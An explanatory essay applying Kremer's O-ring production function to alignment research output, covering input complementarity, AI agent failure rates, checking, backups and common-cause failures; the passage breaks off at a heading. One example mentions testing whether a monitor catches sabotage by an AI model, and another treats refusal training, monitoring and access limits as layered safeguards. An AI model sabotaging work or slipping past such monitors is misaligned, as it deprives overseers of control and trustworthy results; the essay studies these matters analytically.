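# O-ring production functions and alignment research output

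## What it means for inputs to be complementary

An O-ring production function is an economic formula for work made up of several tasks, where a bad mistake in any one task can destroy the value of all the others. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the accident to one joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber sealing rings called O-rings, little more than a quarter of an inch thick, failed to hold back hot gas. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at the next coldest launch, and cold rubber springs back too slowly to close a widening gap. According to the Commission's evidence, no other part of the shuttle contributed to the failure.

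Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) treats the Challenger accident as an extreme case of a common problem, in which one flaw greatly reduces the value of the whole. Garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing. Kremer wanted to explain wages and the income gap between rich and poor countries. Whether his model also describes research on making AI systems safe is a separate question, and the answer affects how such research should be funded and managed. If the work follows the O-ring pattern, an extra researcher often does the most good at the weakest task, whereas if contributions simply add up, the researcher should go wherever they would add the most output.

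### Complements and substitutes

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any set of inputs. The inputs can be hours of labour, machines, materials or, as in Kremer's model, the quality of the work on each task. Two inputs are complements when having more of one, or a better one, makes the other more valuable. Left and right shoes are the textbook case, because a second left shoe is worth nothing to someone who owns only one right shoe. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. Collins gives the example of cleaning in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, taken from a model by the economist Garett Jones. A couple of less skilled cleaners can do the work of one skilled cleaner, because low skill makes the job slower without ruining the result.

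In research, the same two inputs can look like substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied computing power for experiments ("compute") and researchers' labour at AI companies. These can reasonably be called substitutes, because researchers who think harder can choose better experiments and try out ideas on small models first, so they need less compute. But there is also a reasonable case for calling them complements, because researchers must eventually test an idea at scale, however much they think about it first.

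Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When σ is 0, the firm keeps the ratio fixed at any prices, as with left and right shoes. When σ is high, it switches readily to whichever input has become cheaper. The value 1 is an important boundary because, below it, adding more of one input while the scarce input stays fixed only raises output towards a ceiling.

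Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that the two inputs are substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As the models grew, the cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

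Neither estimate is very reliable. The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The comparison is still a useful caution about definitions, because changing what counts as an input changed the result from substitutes to complements for the same companies and years.

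Other recent models assume that inputs are complements or leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets σ between 0 and 1 for the tasks of AI research, which makes them complements by assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for training and data as possible bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the input whose low quality or quantity currently limits output most, and whether any of these inputs becomes one depends on how complementary they are.

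### Why quantity may fail to replace quality

A common way to model skill is to count workers in "efficiency units", so that two people who are each half as productive as a colleague can replace that colleague. Kremer drops this convention for the tasks within a single production process. In his model, a firm cannot replace one good advertising copywriter, chef or quarterback with two mediocre ones. This assumption clearly suits some kinds of work better than others.

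The O-ring model suits mathematics well. A proof with a gap does not establish a theorem, and neither do two proofs with different gaps. Someone might be able to repair one proof with part of the other, but that takes the kind of skill that was missing in the first place. By contrast, two slow but careful people can replace one fast person when the task is labelling ten thousand examples for a dataset. A single research project may contain both kinds of work, so it would be a mistake to classify research as a whole by looking at one task.

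Quantity can replace quality even for proofs, if someone can reliably tell a correct proof from a faulty one. A hundred attempts are then better than one, because only one of them has to be right. But this adds the task of checking, which is also open to error.

### From the weakest input to the strongest

Between shoes and cleaners there are many intermediate cases. The generalised mean is a convenient way to put them on one scale. For two inputs x and y it is

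M = ((x^ρ + y^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

The power mean raises each input to the power ρ, takes the ordinary average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. It is the arithmetic mean at ρ = 1 and the harmonic mean at ρ = −1. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for two inputs is the square root of their product. It approaches the smaller input as ρ falls without limit and the larger input as ρ rises without limit.

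Suppose a piece of work has two tasks, one with a quality of 0.9 and the other 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the combined result, then the result after one task or the other improves by 0.1. The last row is the plain product, which is the form Kremer uses, though it is not a mean.

| Rule | ρ | σ | 0.9 and 0.3 | Stronger task raised to 1.0 | Weaker task raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
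| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | ∞ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | ∞ | none | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Product | – | 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The two right-hand columns show how ρ affects where effort should go. Under the minimum, work on the stronger task is wasted. Under the arithmetic mean, it makes no difference which task improves. Under the maximum, only work on the stronger task helps.

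The exponent ρ and the elasticity σ carry the same information. The formula that Whitfill and Wu fitted to their data is a weighted generalised mean of compute and labour, in which they write the exponent as (σ − 1)/σ. Setting this equal to ρ and solving for σ gives

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Their estimate of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61, between the geometric and arithmetic means, while a σ of zero corresponds to the minimum. The relation has its usual economic meaning only up to ρ = 1. Beyond that point, it is best to concentrate resources on one input, and σ no longer describes a smooth trade between two. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) combines the tasks of a research project with the same kind of mean and interprets the exponent as the strength of bottlenecks. He restricts the exponent to values below 0, which puts σ below 1, but this is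 again an assumption about research rather than a measurement.

### How a product differs from a minimum

The O-ring model multiplies its inputs, so improving any input raises output unless another input is zero. This differs from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which describes the minimum of the inputs. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never exceed the smallest of them, but it still depends on the others. For example, inputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give a product of 0.27. Raising the stronger input from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the product by 11 percent, and raising the weaker one from 0.3 to 0.4 increases it by 33 percent. The weaker input is the better target here only because a step of 0.1 is a larger proportional improvement when the starting point is low. If the stronger input were much easier to improve, it could be right to start there.

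The number of tasks also matters when their qualities are multiplied. If five tasks each have a quality of 0.9, the product is 0.59, while the minimum, the maximum and every mean in the table are 0.9. Work with many tasks can therefore go badly even when no single task is weak.

The product has a σ of exactly 1, like the geometric mean, and some economists reserve the word "complements" (or "gross complements") for a σ below 1. By the broader definition used here, the tasks are complements because an improvement in one is worth more when the other is better. They also produce a bottleneck that a σ of 1 would not normally imply. With ordinary quantities at σ = 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. But quality cannot exceed 1, so a task done at 0.3 limits the whole product to 0.3 or less, however well people do everything else.

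Kremer also considers a milder version that raises the product to a small power, so that differences in skill lead to smaller differences in output instead of larger ones. He regards the choice between the versions as an empirical question, and the answer presumably varies by industry. Which version fits research has to be determined from data.

### Three levels of alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, ways of examining what happens inside a model, tests for dangerous behaviour, and theory. Its output consists of findings, methods and tools. This output is distinct from the safety of a particular AI system, since a company can ignore a sound method or apply it badly.

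Benjamin Jones points out that a model of research tasks can apply to a narrow outcome, such as the structure of one protein, or to broader ones, such as a drug for a specific cancer or human longevity in general. This is also true of alignment research, and a formula that fits at one level may not fit at another.

Jones lists the steps of a single project as defining a question, developing an approach, collecting and analysing data, and writing up the results. A team might, for example, test whether a monitoring program can detect sabotage by an AI model. If the team mislabels which of the model's actions were sabotage, the experiment has little value, and good code and careful statistics will not restore it, much as the shuttle's working parts could not make up for its failed O-ring.

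A field contains many such projects, and their outputs can add even though quality multiplies across the steps within each one. Suppose ten independent projects each have five steps of quality 0.9. Each project retains 0.59 of its full value, so the field produces 5.9. If one project fails completely, the field loses a tenth of its output and the other nine projects are unaffected. Simple addition no longer applies if later papers rely on the failed one. It also doesn't apply if the field needs a single decisive result, because output then depends almost entirely on the best paper and the rule is closer to taking the maximum.

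A developer might protect a deployed model by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and restricting which files and programs it can reach. If safety requires all of these measures to work, their reliabilities multiply. If any one of them is enough to stop the harm, a strong monitor makes the quality of the training less important. Kremer mentions a backup pilot as a similar case, since one pilot's skill is worth less when the other is good.

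Backups help less when one fault can disable several of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each of Challenger's booster joints had two O-rings, a primary and a secondary, but the cold on the morning of the launch affected both.

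## How Kremer's O-ring formula works

Kremer describes a firm whose product needs n tasks, such as installing the brakes in a car factory or waiting on tables in a restaurant. Each worker has a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. The firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) n B

Here y is output, E(y) is its average over many attempts, and k is capital, such as machines and buildings. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. With one worker per task and one unit of capital, a perfect team would therefore produce n B, and a real team produces on average n B times the product of its workers' qualities. If B is 1, ten perfect workers produce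 10, while ten workers with a quality of 0.95 produce 5.99 on average.

Kremer assigns one worker to each task only for simplicity, and n is the number of tasks, not people. The firm can also copy the whole process as often as it likes, so more workers can raise output, but only by running more copies. For example, a restaurant owner who cannot find a good chef can open a second restaurant with another mediocre chef, but both restaurants will be mediocre.

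### What a quality of 0.95 means

Workers who make very different kinds of mistakes can have the same q of 0.95. One does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product. Another always does it slightly badly, so the product keeps 95 percent of its value. Kremer also describes a worker who is perfect half the time and otherwise makes a mistake that lowers the product's value to 90 percent. The formula treats them alike because it uses only averages, and he assumes that firms care only about averages.

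The difference can matter in research. Suppose a hundred projects have ten tasks each, all with a quality of 0.95. If every mistake is fatal, about sixty projects are sound and forty are worthless. If every worker is slightly imprecise, all hundred projects keep about 60 percent of their value. A funder who needs one fully sound result does better in the first case, provided someone can tell which projects are sound. Someone who must rely on a single project without checking it might prefer the second.

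Multiplying averages is correct only if mistakes are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. Kremer assumes they are. He also assumes at first that the technology fixes the number of tasks, but relaxes this second assumption later.

### Small differences in skill

The table gives the share of full value that a team achieves when all its members have the same quality.

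| Quality at every task | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

Workers with a quality of 0.99 are 10 percent better at each task than workers with a quality of 0.90, but over ten tasks they produce 2.6 times as much. As a rule of thumb, improving quality by one percent at all n tasks raises output by about n percent.

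Capital widens the gap because a mistake wastes spending on equipment as well as labour, so firms do best to give more equipment to reliable workers. Output then rises with quality raised to the power n/(1 − α) instead of n. With ten tasks and an α of one third, the power is 15, and the better team produces 4.2 times as much. Kremer uses this to explain how modest differences in skill between countries could accompany enormous differences in income. Compute may have a similar effect in AI research, because a badly designed experiment also wastes computing time.

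The physicist Shockley (1957) applied the same arithmetic to scientists much earlier. His paper *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider spread than in running or speaking speed. The blog essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes one of his explanations. A researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, and persisting through revisions. If the rate of publishing is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, someone 50 percent above average at all eight publishes almost 26 times as much as the average person.

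The wide spread does not prove that the hurdles multiply. Early success can attract funding and colleagues that lead to more success, which would also put a few researchers far ahead of the rest. The essay's author concedes in the discussion below it that this may be the true explanation. Publication counts are also a poor measure of how many papers are right.

### One weak member and two weak tasks

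Suppose one member of a ten-person team has a quality of 0.5. If the other nine have a quality of 0.99, that person lowers the team's result from 0.90 of full value to 0.46, a loss of about 0.45. If the other nine have a quality of 0.9, the same person lowers the result from 0.35 to 0.19, a loss of about 0.155. Both teams lose roughly half of what they would otherwise produce, but the strong team loses more of full value because it would otherwise produce much more. *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* (Collins, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which nine faultless workers and one who fails half the time produce half as much as ten faultless workers.

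A good replacement adds more value to a stronger team. Someone of quality 0.9 who takes over the weak task adds 0.37 of full value in the team of 0.99s but only 0.155 in the team of 0.9s. If both projects are equally important, the replacement should go to the strong team, even though the other team makes more mistakes. Kremer's results on wages and on the grouping of strong workers follow from this property.

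He also considers what happens if every worker in the economy becomes half as good at two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 percent, since half of a half is a quarter. The gain from better work on any other task also falls by 75 percent, because the formula multiplies that gain by the same quarter. People who do the other tasks then have less reason to invest in their skills. As they invest less, quality falls further, and so does everyone's incentive to improve.

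Repairing one weak task is also worth less when another task is weak. Repairing the first raises output from 25 to 50 percent of its old level, and repairing the second then raises it to 100. If different people are responsible for the two tasks, each may decide that a gain of 25 points doesn't justify the repair, although both repairs together would gain 75. Kremer makes a related point about public goods such as electricity and transport, where markets may leave a bottleneck in place even though removing it would be very valuable.

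A firm can avoid unreliable suppliers by doing their work itself, but it then has a longer chain of tasks in which something can go wrong. According to Kremer, McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef in Russia nor import it, so it arranged its own production. A research team that builds its own software because it distrusts existing tools faces the same trade-off.

### How many tasks to take on

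Kremer next lets firms choose n, the number of tasks. A manufacturer of video recorders could make a simple $150 player or an $800 machine with a timer, a remote control and a function that cuts out commercials. Making the expensive machine involves more tasks because there are more places where a mistake would lower the value of the whole. Dividing the same work more finely does not add tasks, because a mistake is no more likely when one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut than when one worker does both.

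Let B(n) be the value per task of a faultless product with n tasks. This value rises with n, at least at first, but each further task adds less than the one before. If all members of a team have quality q and capital is left out, output per worker is

qⁿ B(n)

An extra task raises B(n) but also multiplies the result by q once more. To find the best n, take the logarithm, which is n log q + log B(n), and set its rate of change with respect to n to zero. This gives

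−log q = B′(n)/B(n)

where B′(n) is the rate at which B rises with n. The right-hand side is the proportional gain in value from one more task. The left-hand side is the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake. Kremer starts from the firm's profit and reaches the same condition, because competition makes each worker's wage equal to output per worker and the wage terms cancel.

For a team with quality 0.99, −log q is about 0.01, so another task is worthwhile as long as it raises the value per task by more than one percent. For a team with quality 0.90, the threshold is 10.5 percent. Since the gains shrink with each task, the less reliable team has to stop adding tasks much earlier.

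The size of the effect depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose B(n) is the square root of n, so that quadrupling the number of tasks doubles the value per task. The condition then becomes n = 1/(−2 log q). The best number of tasks is about 5 for a quality of 0.90, 10 for 0.95 and 50 for 0.99, and output per worker is 1.3, 1.9 and 4.3. The team with quality 0.99 would produce 1.6 times as much per worker as the team with quality 0.90 if both took on 5 tasks, but it produces more than three times as much when it takes on 50.

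In this example all three teams keep about 60 percent of full value, even though their skill differs greatly. The exact match comes from the choice of a square root, but when teams choose their own projects, the share that succeed is generally a poor measure of how reliable the teams are. A laboratory whose ambitious experiments fail 40 percent of the time may be much more careful at each step than one with the same failure rate on simple experiments.

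As evidence for this part of the model, Kremer points out that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. He also cites Christopher Clague, who found that poor countries are relatively inefficient in industries that use inputs from many other sectors. He accepts that each fact could have other causes.

### When mistakes are not independent

Imagine a project with ten tasks that each succeed 90 percent of the time, where the project is worthless if any task fails. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten tasks succeed is 0.35. If the tasks always succeed or fail together, it is 0.9, because all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of projects. This could happen if the whole team sometimes misunderstands the research question. If each project instead had exactly one mistake, equally likely to be in any task, every task would still succeed 90 percent of the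 time, but no project would succeed. The tasks' success rates alone therefore only narrow the project's chance of success to between 0 and 0.9.

When mistakes overlap as much as possible, the chance that every task succeeds equals the lowest of the tasks' success probabilities instead of their product. Nine tasks at 0.9 and one at 0.5 then all succeed half the time. Improving any of the nine better tasks doesn't raise that chance, and adding another task at 0.9 doesn't lower it. Overlap is harmful for backups, as with the two O-rings in each of Challenger's joints, because the backup is then more likely to fail when the main part does.

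Partial overlap can come from differences between projects. Suppose half of all projects are easy, so every task succeeds, and the other half are hard, with a quality of 0.8 per task. The average quality is again 0.9, but ten tasks all succeed in 55 percent of projects. With twenty tasks the figure is 51 percent, compared with 12 percent under the plain formula. Only the mix of easy and hard projects produces this pattern. Workers' risk of a mistake never changes within a project, though someone who saw only the overall success rates might conclude that workers become more careful as a project goes on.

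This problem has complicated the analysis of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, records how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the data fitted reasonably well with agents having a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. This is the O-ring product with a number of tasks proportional to the length of the job, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. It implies that the longest job an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. People did much better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about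 half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate below one percent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets the risk change during a task, and for every model the estimated risk fell as the task went on. Agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant risk implies. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve cannot establish that the risk falls within a task, because tasks that differ in difficulty could produce the same curve even if the risk within each one were constant or rising.

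Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish these cases. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's finding that all attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of METR's sets of runs. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. This suggests that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. In his own analysis of METR's runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls within a task. That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and he says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. His argument about what the curve can show is better supported, because it follows from long-established results in statistics.

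Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested independence more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of common words, each with an assigned number. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required neither planning nor outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

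Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of errors in the earlier answers in the conversation. The more errors a model's previous answers contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided this effect.

In an O-ring process, errors that only occur after an earlier error do no further damage if one mistake already makes the result worthless. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the average accuracies would give too low an estimate, because the averages include those later errors. But accuracy at turn 100 was also below its starting level when the conversation contained no errors. That decline lowers the chance of a perfect result, and a formula with the same q at every step would not account for it.

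### What counts as one task

The number of tasks depends partly on how the job is described. In Kremer's example, a waiter can be described as performing one task with a quality of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same product, because 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.97. Counting three tasks but giving each the quality of the whole job would wrongly lower the result to 0.91. So even if research has ten steps, no one can tell how fragile it is without measuring quality on those same ten steps.

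The rule that one percent more quality at every task raises output by n percent also depends on how the job is divided into tasks. If the waiter's job counts as one task and he does it one percent better, output rises by one percent. If it counts as three tasks and he does each one percent better, output rises by three percent. Ord's version of the model avoids this problem by measuring risk per minute of human work, so an hour-long job has the same chance of success whether it counts as one task or six. Kremer is confident that a car involves more tasks than a bicycle, but finds it harder to say how many either has.

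Over longer periods, people can also change which tasks a result needs. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, find the O-ring model most convincing for individual workers and less so for whole economies, where people can reorganise work around a weak link. Benzell gives the example of spaceflight, where there are now several ways to reach space, each with its own weak link, so any one weak link matters less. These are informal judgements from a podcast, but a research team that is bad at one step can likewise sometimes answer its question with a method that does not need that step.

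### Increasing or decreasing returns

In the plain formula, output rises faster than skill, which economists call increasing returns. Kremer's milder variant, which has decreasing returns, is

y = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^φ, with φ between 0 and 1/n

The limit on φ means that if every quality rises by one percent, output rises by less than one percent. With ten tasks and a φ of 0.05, a team of 0.99s produces 0.995 of full value and a team of 0.90s produces 0.949. The better team produces 5 percent more, whereas under the plain formula it produces 2.6 times as much. Replacing one of the 0.99s with a 0.5 lowers the team's output by about 0.03 of full value, compared with 0.45 under the plain formula. A weak member therefore does little harm, though a quality of zero still reduces output to zero.

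Tasks are still complements in this variant, and strong workers still gain the most from strong colleagues. Evidence that good researchers tend to work together therefore cannot show which version applies to research. Determining this requires data on how steeply output rises with quality, or on how much damage one weak contributor does.

Kremer concentrates on increasing returns, but he derives one testable difference between the two versions. If skill is distributed symmetrically, the plain formula predicts that a few people will produce far more than the rest, while the variant predicts that a few will produce far less. The publication rates Shockley found look more like what the plain formula predicts, but they support it only if skill is distributed symmetrically and early success does not itself bring later success.

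## How checking, redoing and backups change the result

In Kremer's formula, the gain from improving one task is proportional to the product of the other tasks' qualities, so checking one task raises the result more when the team also checks the others. Suppose each of ten tasks has a quality of 0.9, and a check catches and repairs half the mistakes in a task, raising its quality to 0.95. Checking one task raises the result from 0.349 to 0.368, a gain of 0.019. Checking all ten raises it to 0.599, a gain of 0.250, which is about 13 times as large.

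The basic O-ring formula leaves out checking. Kremer assumes that workers do all the tasks at the same time, so nobody can notice a mistake and stop. Real teams often can, which changes how much a mistake reduces output.

### The cost of one sound product

Suppose a product needs ten tasks, each attempt at a task succeeds 90 percent of the time, and any failure makes the product worthless. A team works until it has one sound product. The number of task-runs (attempts at a single task) this takes depends on when the team discovers a failure and how much it then has to redo.

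If the team can test only the finished product, it has to do all ten tasks before it learns anything. A full round succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the team needs 1/0.349 = 2.87 rounds on average. Each round takes ten task-runs, which gives

n/qⁿ = 10/0.349 = 28.7

Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, arrives at the same formula for an assembly line where each worker turns up with probability q and the firm has to pay everyone anyway.

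Now suppose the team notices each failure at once, but the failure destroys everything done so far, as when a sculptor cracks the block. Let E(k) be the average number of task-runs needed to complete k tasks in a row. The team needs E(k − 1) runs to complete the earlier tasks and one more to attempt task k. With probability 1 − q that attempt fails and the team is back at the beginning, with E(k) runs still ahead of it. So

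E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) E(k)

and therefore E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/q. Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this n times gives

1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ = (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q) qⁿ) = 18.7

Sobel gives this formula too. The team saves ten task-runs compared with a final test because it stops working on products that are already ruined.

The team needs the fewest attempts when it notices each failure immediately and redoes only the failed task. Each task then takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected total is n/q = 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1 attempts.

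| Task-runs per sound product, at a quality of 0.9 | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team discovers failures only at the end | 8.5 | 28.7 | 165 | 9,700 |
| Team notices at once, but the product is lost | 6.9 | 18.7 | 72 | 1,930 |
| Team notices at once and redoes one task | 5.6 | 11.1 | 22 | 56 |

Attempts fail equally often in all three rows, so the failure rate cannot explain the differences between them. With ten tasks, the first row needs 17.6 more task-runs than the last. Finding failures late accounts for ten of these, and losing sound work accounts for the other 7.6. With 50 tasks, finding failures late accounts for about 80 percent of the difference.

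Even the first row assumes a perfect test at the end. In Kremer's original case there is no such test, so the team stops after ten task-runs with a product that is sound 35 percent of the time, and cannot tell whether it has succeeded. O-ring losses therefore come more from faults going undetected than from the faults themselves.

Redoing single tasks also removes most of the interaction between them. If the qualities differ, the total number of task-runs becomes 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₙ, and output per task-run is the harmonic mean of the qualities divided by n. Improving a task from 0.9 to 0.95 saves about 0.06 task-runs, however good or bad the other tasks are. If one of ten tasks drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the total rises from 11.1 to 12, compared with a rise from 28.7 to 51.6 when there is only a final test.

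The comparison leaves out the work of checking. If a check takes as much work as a task-run, completing ten tasks takes the equivalent of 22.2 task-runs when every task is checked and 31.5 when there is a single test at the end of each round. For five tasks, the totals are 11.1 and 10.2, so testing only at the end takes slightly less work. Redoing a task also helps only if the second attempt has a fresh chance of success, because a task that nobody on the team knows how to do will fail every time. The team must also be able to recognise a failure, and it is not obvious that it can in alignment research.

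### Saving finished work

In many jobs, a mistake destroys more than one task's work but not all of it. Sobel's example is a person who counts a thousand one-dollar bills and has to start again after losing count. The person can avoid starting over by setting finished piles aside. A mistake then means recounting at most one pile, but the person also has to count the piles and, for a large job, the piles of piles.

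Sobel calculates the best pile size. If each step succeeds with probability p and each pile has r bills, counting n bills takes on average

(n − 1)(1 − pʳ)/(pʳ (r − 1)(1 − p))

steps. When p is 0.99, the best pile has 14 or 15 bills, and counting a thousand takes about 1,160 steps. Without piles it takes 2.3 million. The best size depends on how often people make mistakes and hardly at all on the size of the job, so a job twice as large takes about twice as long.

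The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds small units and then joins them, while the other assembles each watch all at once and loses the whole watch when someone interrupts. The first finishes more watches. A research team works like the first watchmaker when it tests a dataset thoroughly and then does the analysis without changing it.

The order of the work also matters when failed work is redone, though it makes no difference in the plain formula. Suppose a job has two steps, one worker succeeds half the time and the other 90 percent of the time, and any failure sends the job back to the start. Finishing the job takes an average of 3.3 step attempts if the less accurate worker goes first and 4.2 if that worker goes last, because a late mistake wastes more work. Sobel concludes that the most accurate workers should do the final steps and get most of the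 training in accuracy. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done acceptable work on the canvas and the rest of the figure.

These results depend on people knowing when they have made a mistake. Sobel points out that if they don't, dividing the job may gain nothing. It can still help in some cases, as in an example he takes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two prisoners who cannot communicate have agreed to escape on the same day, months ahead. They are more likely to escape on the same day if they count three full moons and five days than if they count 89 sunrises.

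### Backups and shared causes

A team that can't detect failures can still make them less likely by having two people attempt each task. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This raises the quality of the task to 0.99, and ten such tasks all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, instead of 0.35. In general, with k attempts at each of n tasks, the chance of success is

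(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)ⁿ

Sobel uses this formula for an assembly line with several workers assigned to each step, where only one of them has to turn up. Running two copies of the whole project helps much less than attempting each task twice. Each copy fails with probability 0.651, because one failed task spoils it, so at least one copy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.651² = 0.58.

Sobel also considers one substitute who can fill in at any step. If the substitute is as dependable as everyone else, this eleventh worker raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.70. If all workers earn the same, a sound product then costs 15.8 worker-shifts, compared with 22.1 when every step has two workers. But the substitute has to know which step needs help, and a subtle mistake in an analysis is harder to spot than an absent worker.

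In research, someone also has to choose between the attempts. If two analysts reach different answers, they know that something is wrong, so the second attempt serves as a check as well as a backup. They still have to find out which of them made the mistake. If both make the same mistake, their answers agree, and the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

Shared causes of failure greatly reduce the value of a backup. Suppose each attempt still fails 10 percent of the time, but half of these failures come from something that spoils both attempts, such as an error in the instructions. The calculation for one task is:

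- The shared cause spoils both attempts with probability 0.05.
- In the remaining 95 percent of cases, each attempt fails separately with probability 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, so both fail with probability 0.0028.
- The task fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0028 = 0.053, which leaves a quality of 0.947.

The probability that all ten tasks succeed is then 0.947¹⁰, or 0.58, instead of 0.90. A third attempt at each task raises it only to 0.598, and no number of attempts can raise it above 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. If failures were independent, a third attempt would raise it to 0.99.

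Backups that share causes of failure can even waste work. If the team can test the finished product and start again, single attempts take 28.7 task-runs per sound product and independent double attempts take 22.1, but double attempts that share half their failures take 34.3. The last figure assumes that the shared cause may be absent in the next round, whereas an error in the instructions would probably still be there.

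Sah (1991) describes the Moore–Shannon theorem, an engineering result that shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. He adds that this requires an infinite number of parts, and so an infinite cost. Even an infinite number would not be enough if a shared cause could make all the parts fail together.

### Checkers who make mistakes

Anyone who checks research will miss some faults and reject some sound work. Let d be the share of faulty attempts that the checker catches and f the share of sound attempts that the checker wrongly rejects. The team redoes whatever the checker rejects. An attempt at a task passes with probability

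q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)

and the share of passing work that is really sound is q(1 − f) divided by this number. The table applies it to ten tasks with a quality of 0.9, and leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Faults caught | Sound work rejected | Task-runs | Chance that all ten tasks are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0% | 10.5 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 10% | 11.6 | 0.55 |
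| 90% | 0% | 11.0 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 10% | 12.2 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 50% | 21.7 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 20.0 | 0.35 |

Missed faults harm the result more than false alarms do, since false alarms mainly waste work. A checker who catches 90 percent of faults is very useful even if a tenth of the sound work has to be redone. But a checker who rejects sound work as often as faulty work doubles the amount of work without improving the result.

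False alarms do more harm when people abandon rejected work than when they redo it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an initiative to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. The organisers claimed that one paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Without that second check, a sound result would have counted as refuted.

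### One approval or everyone's

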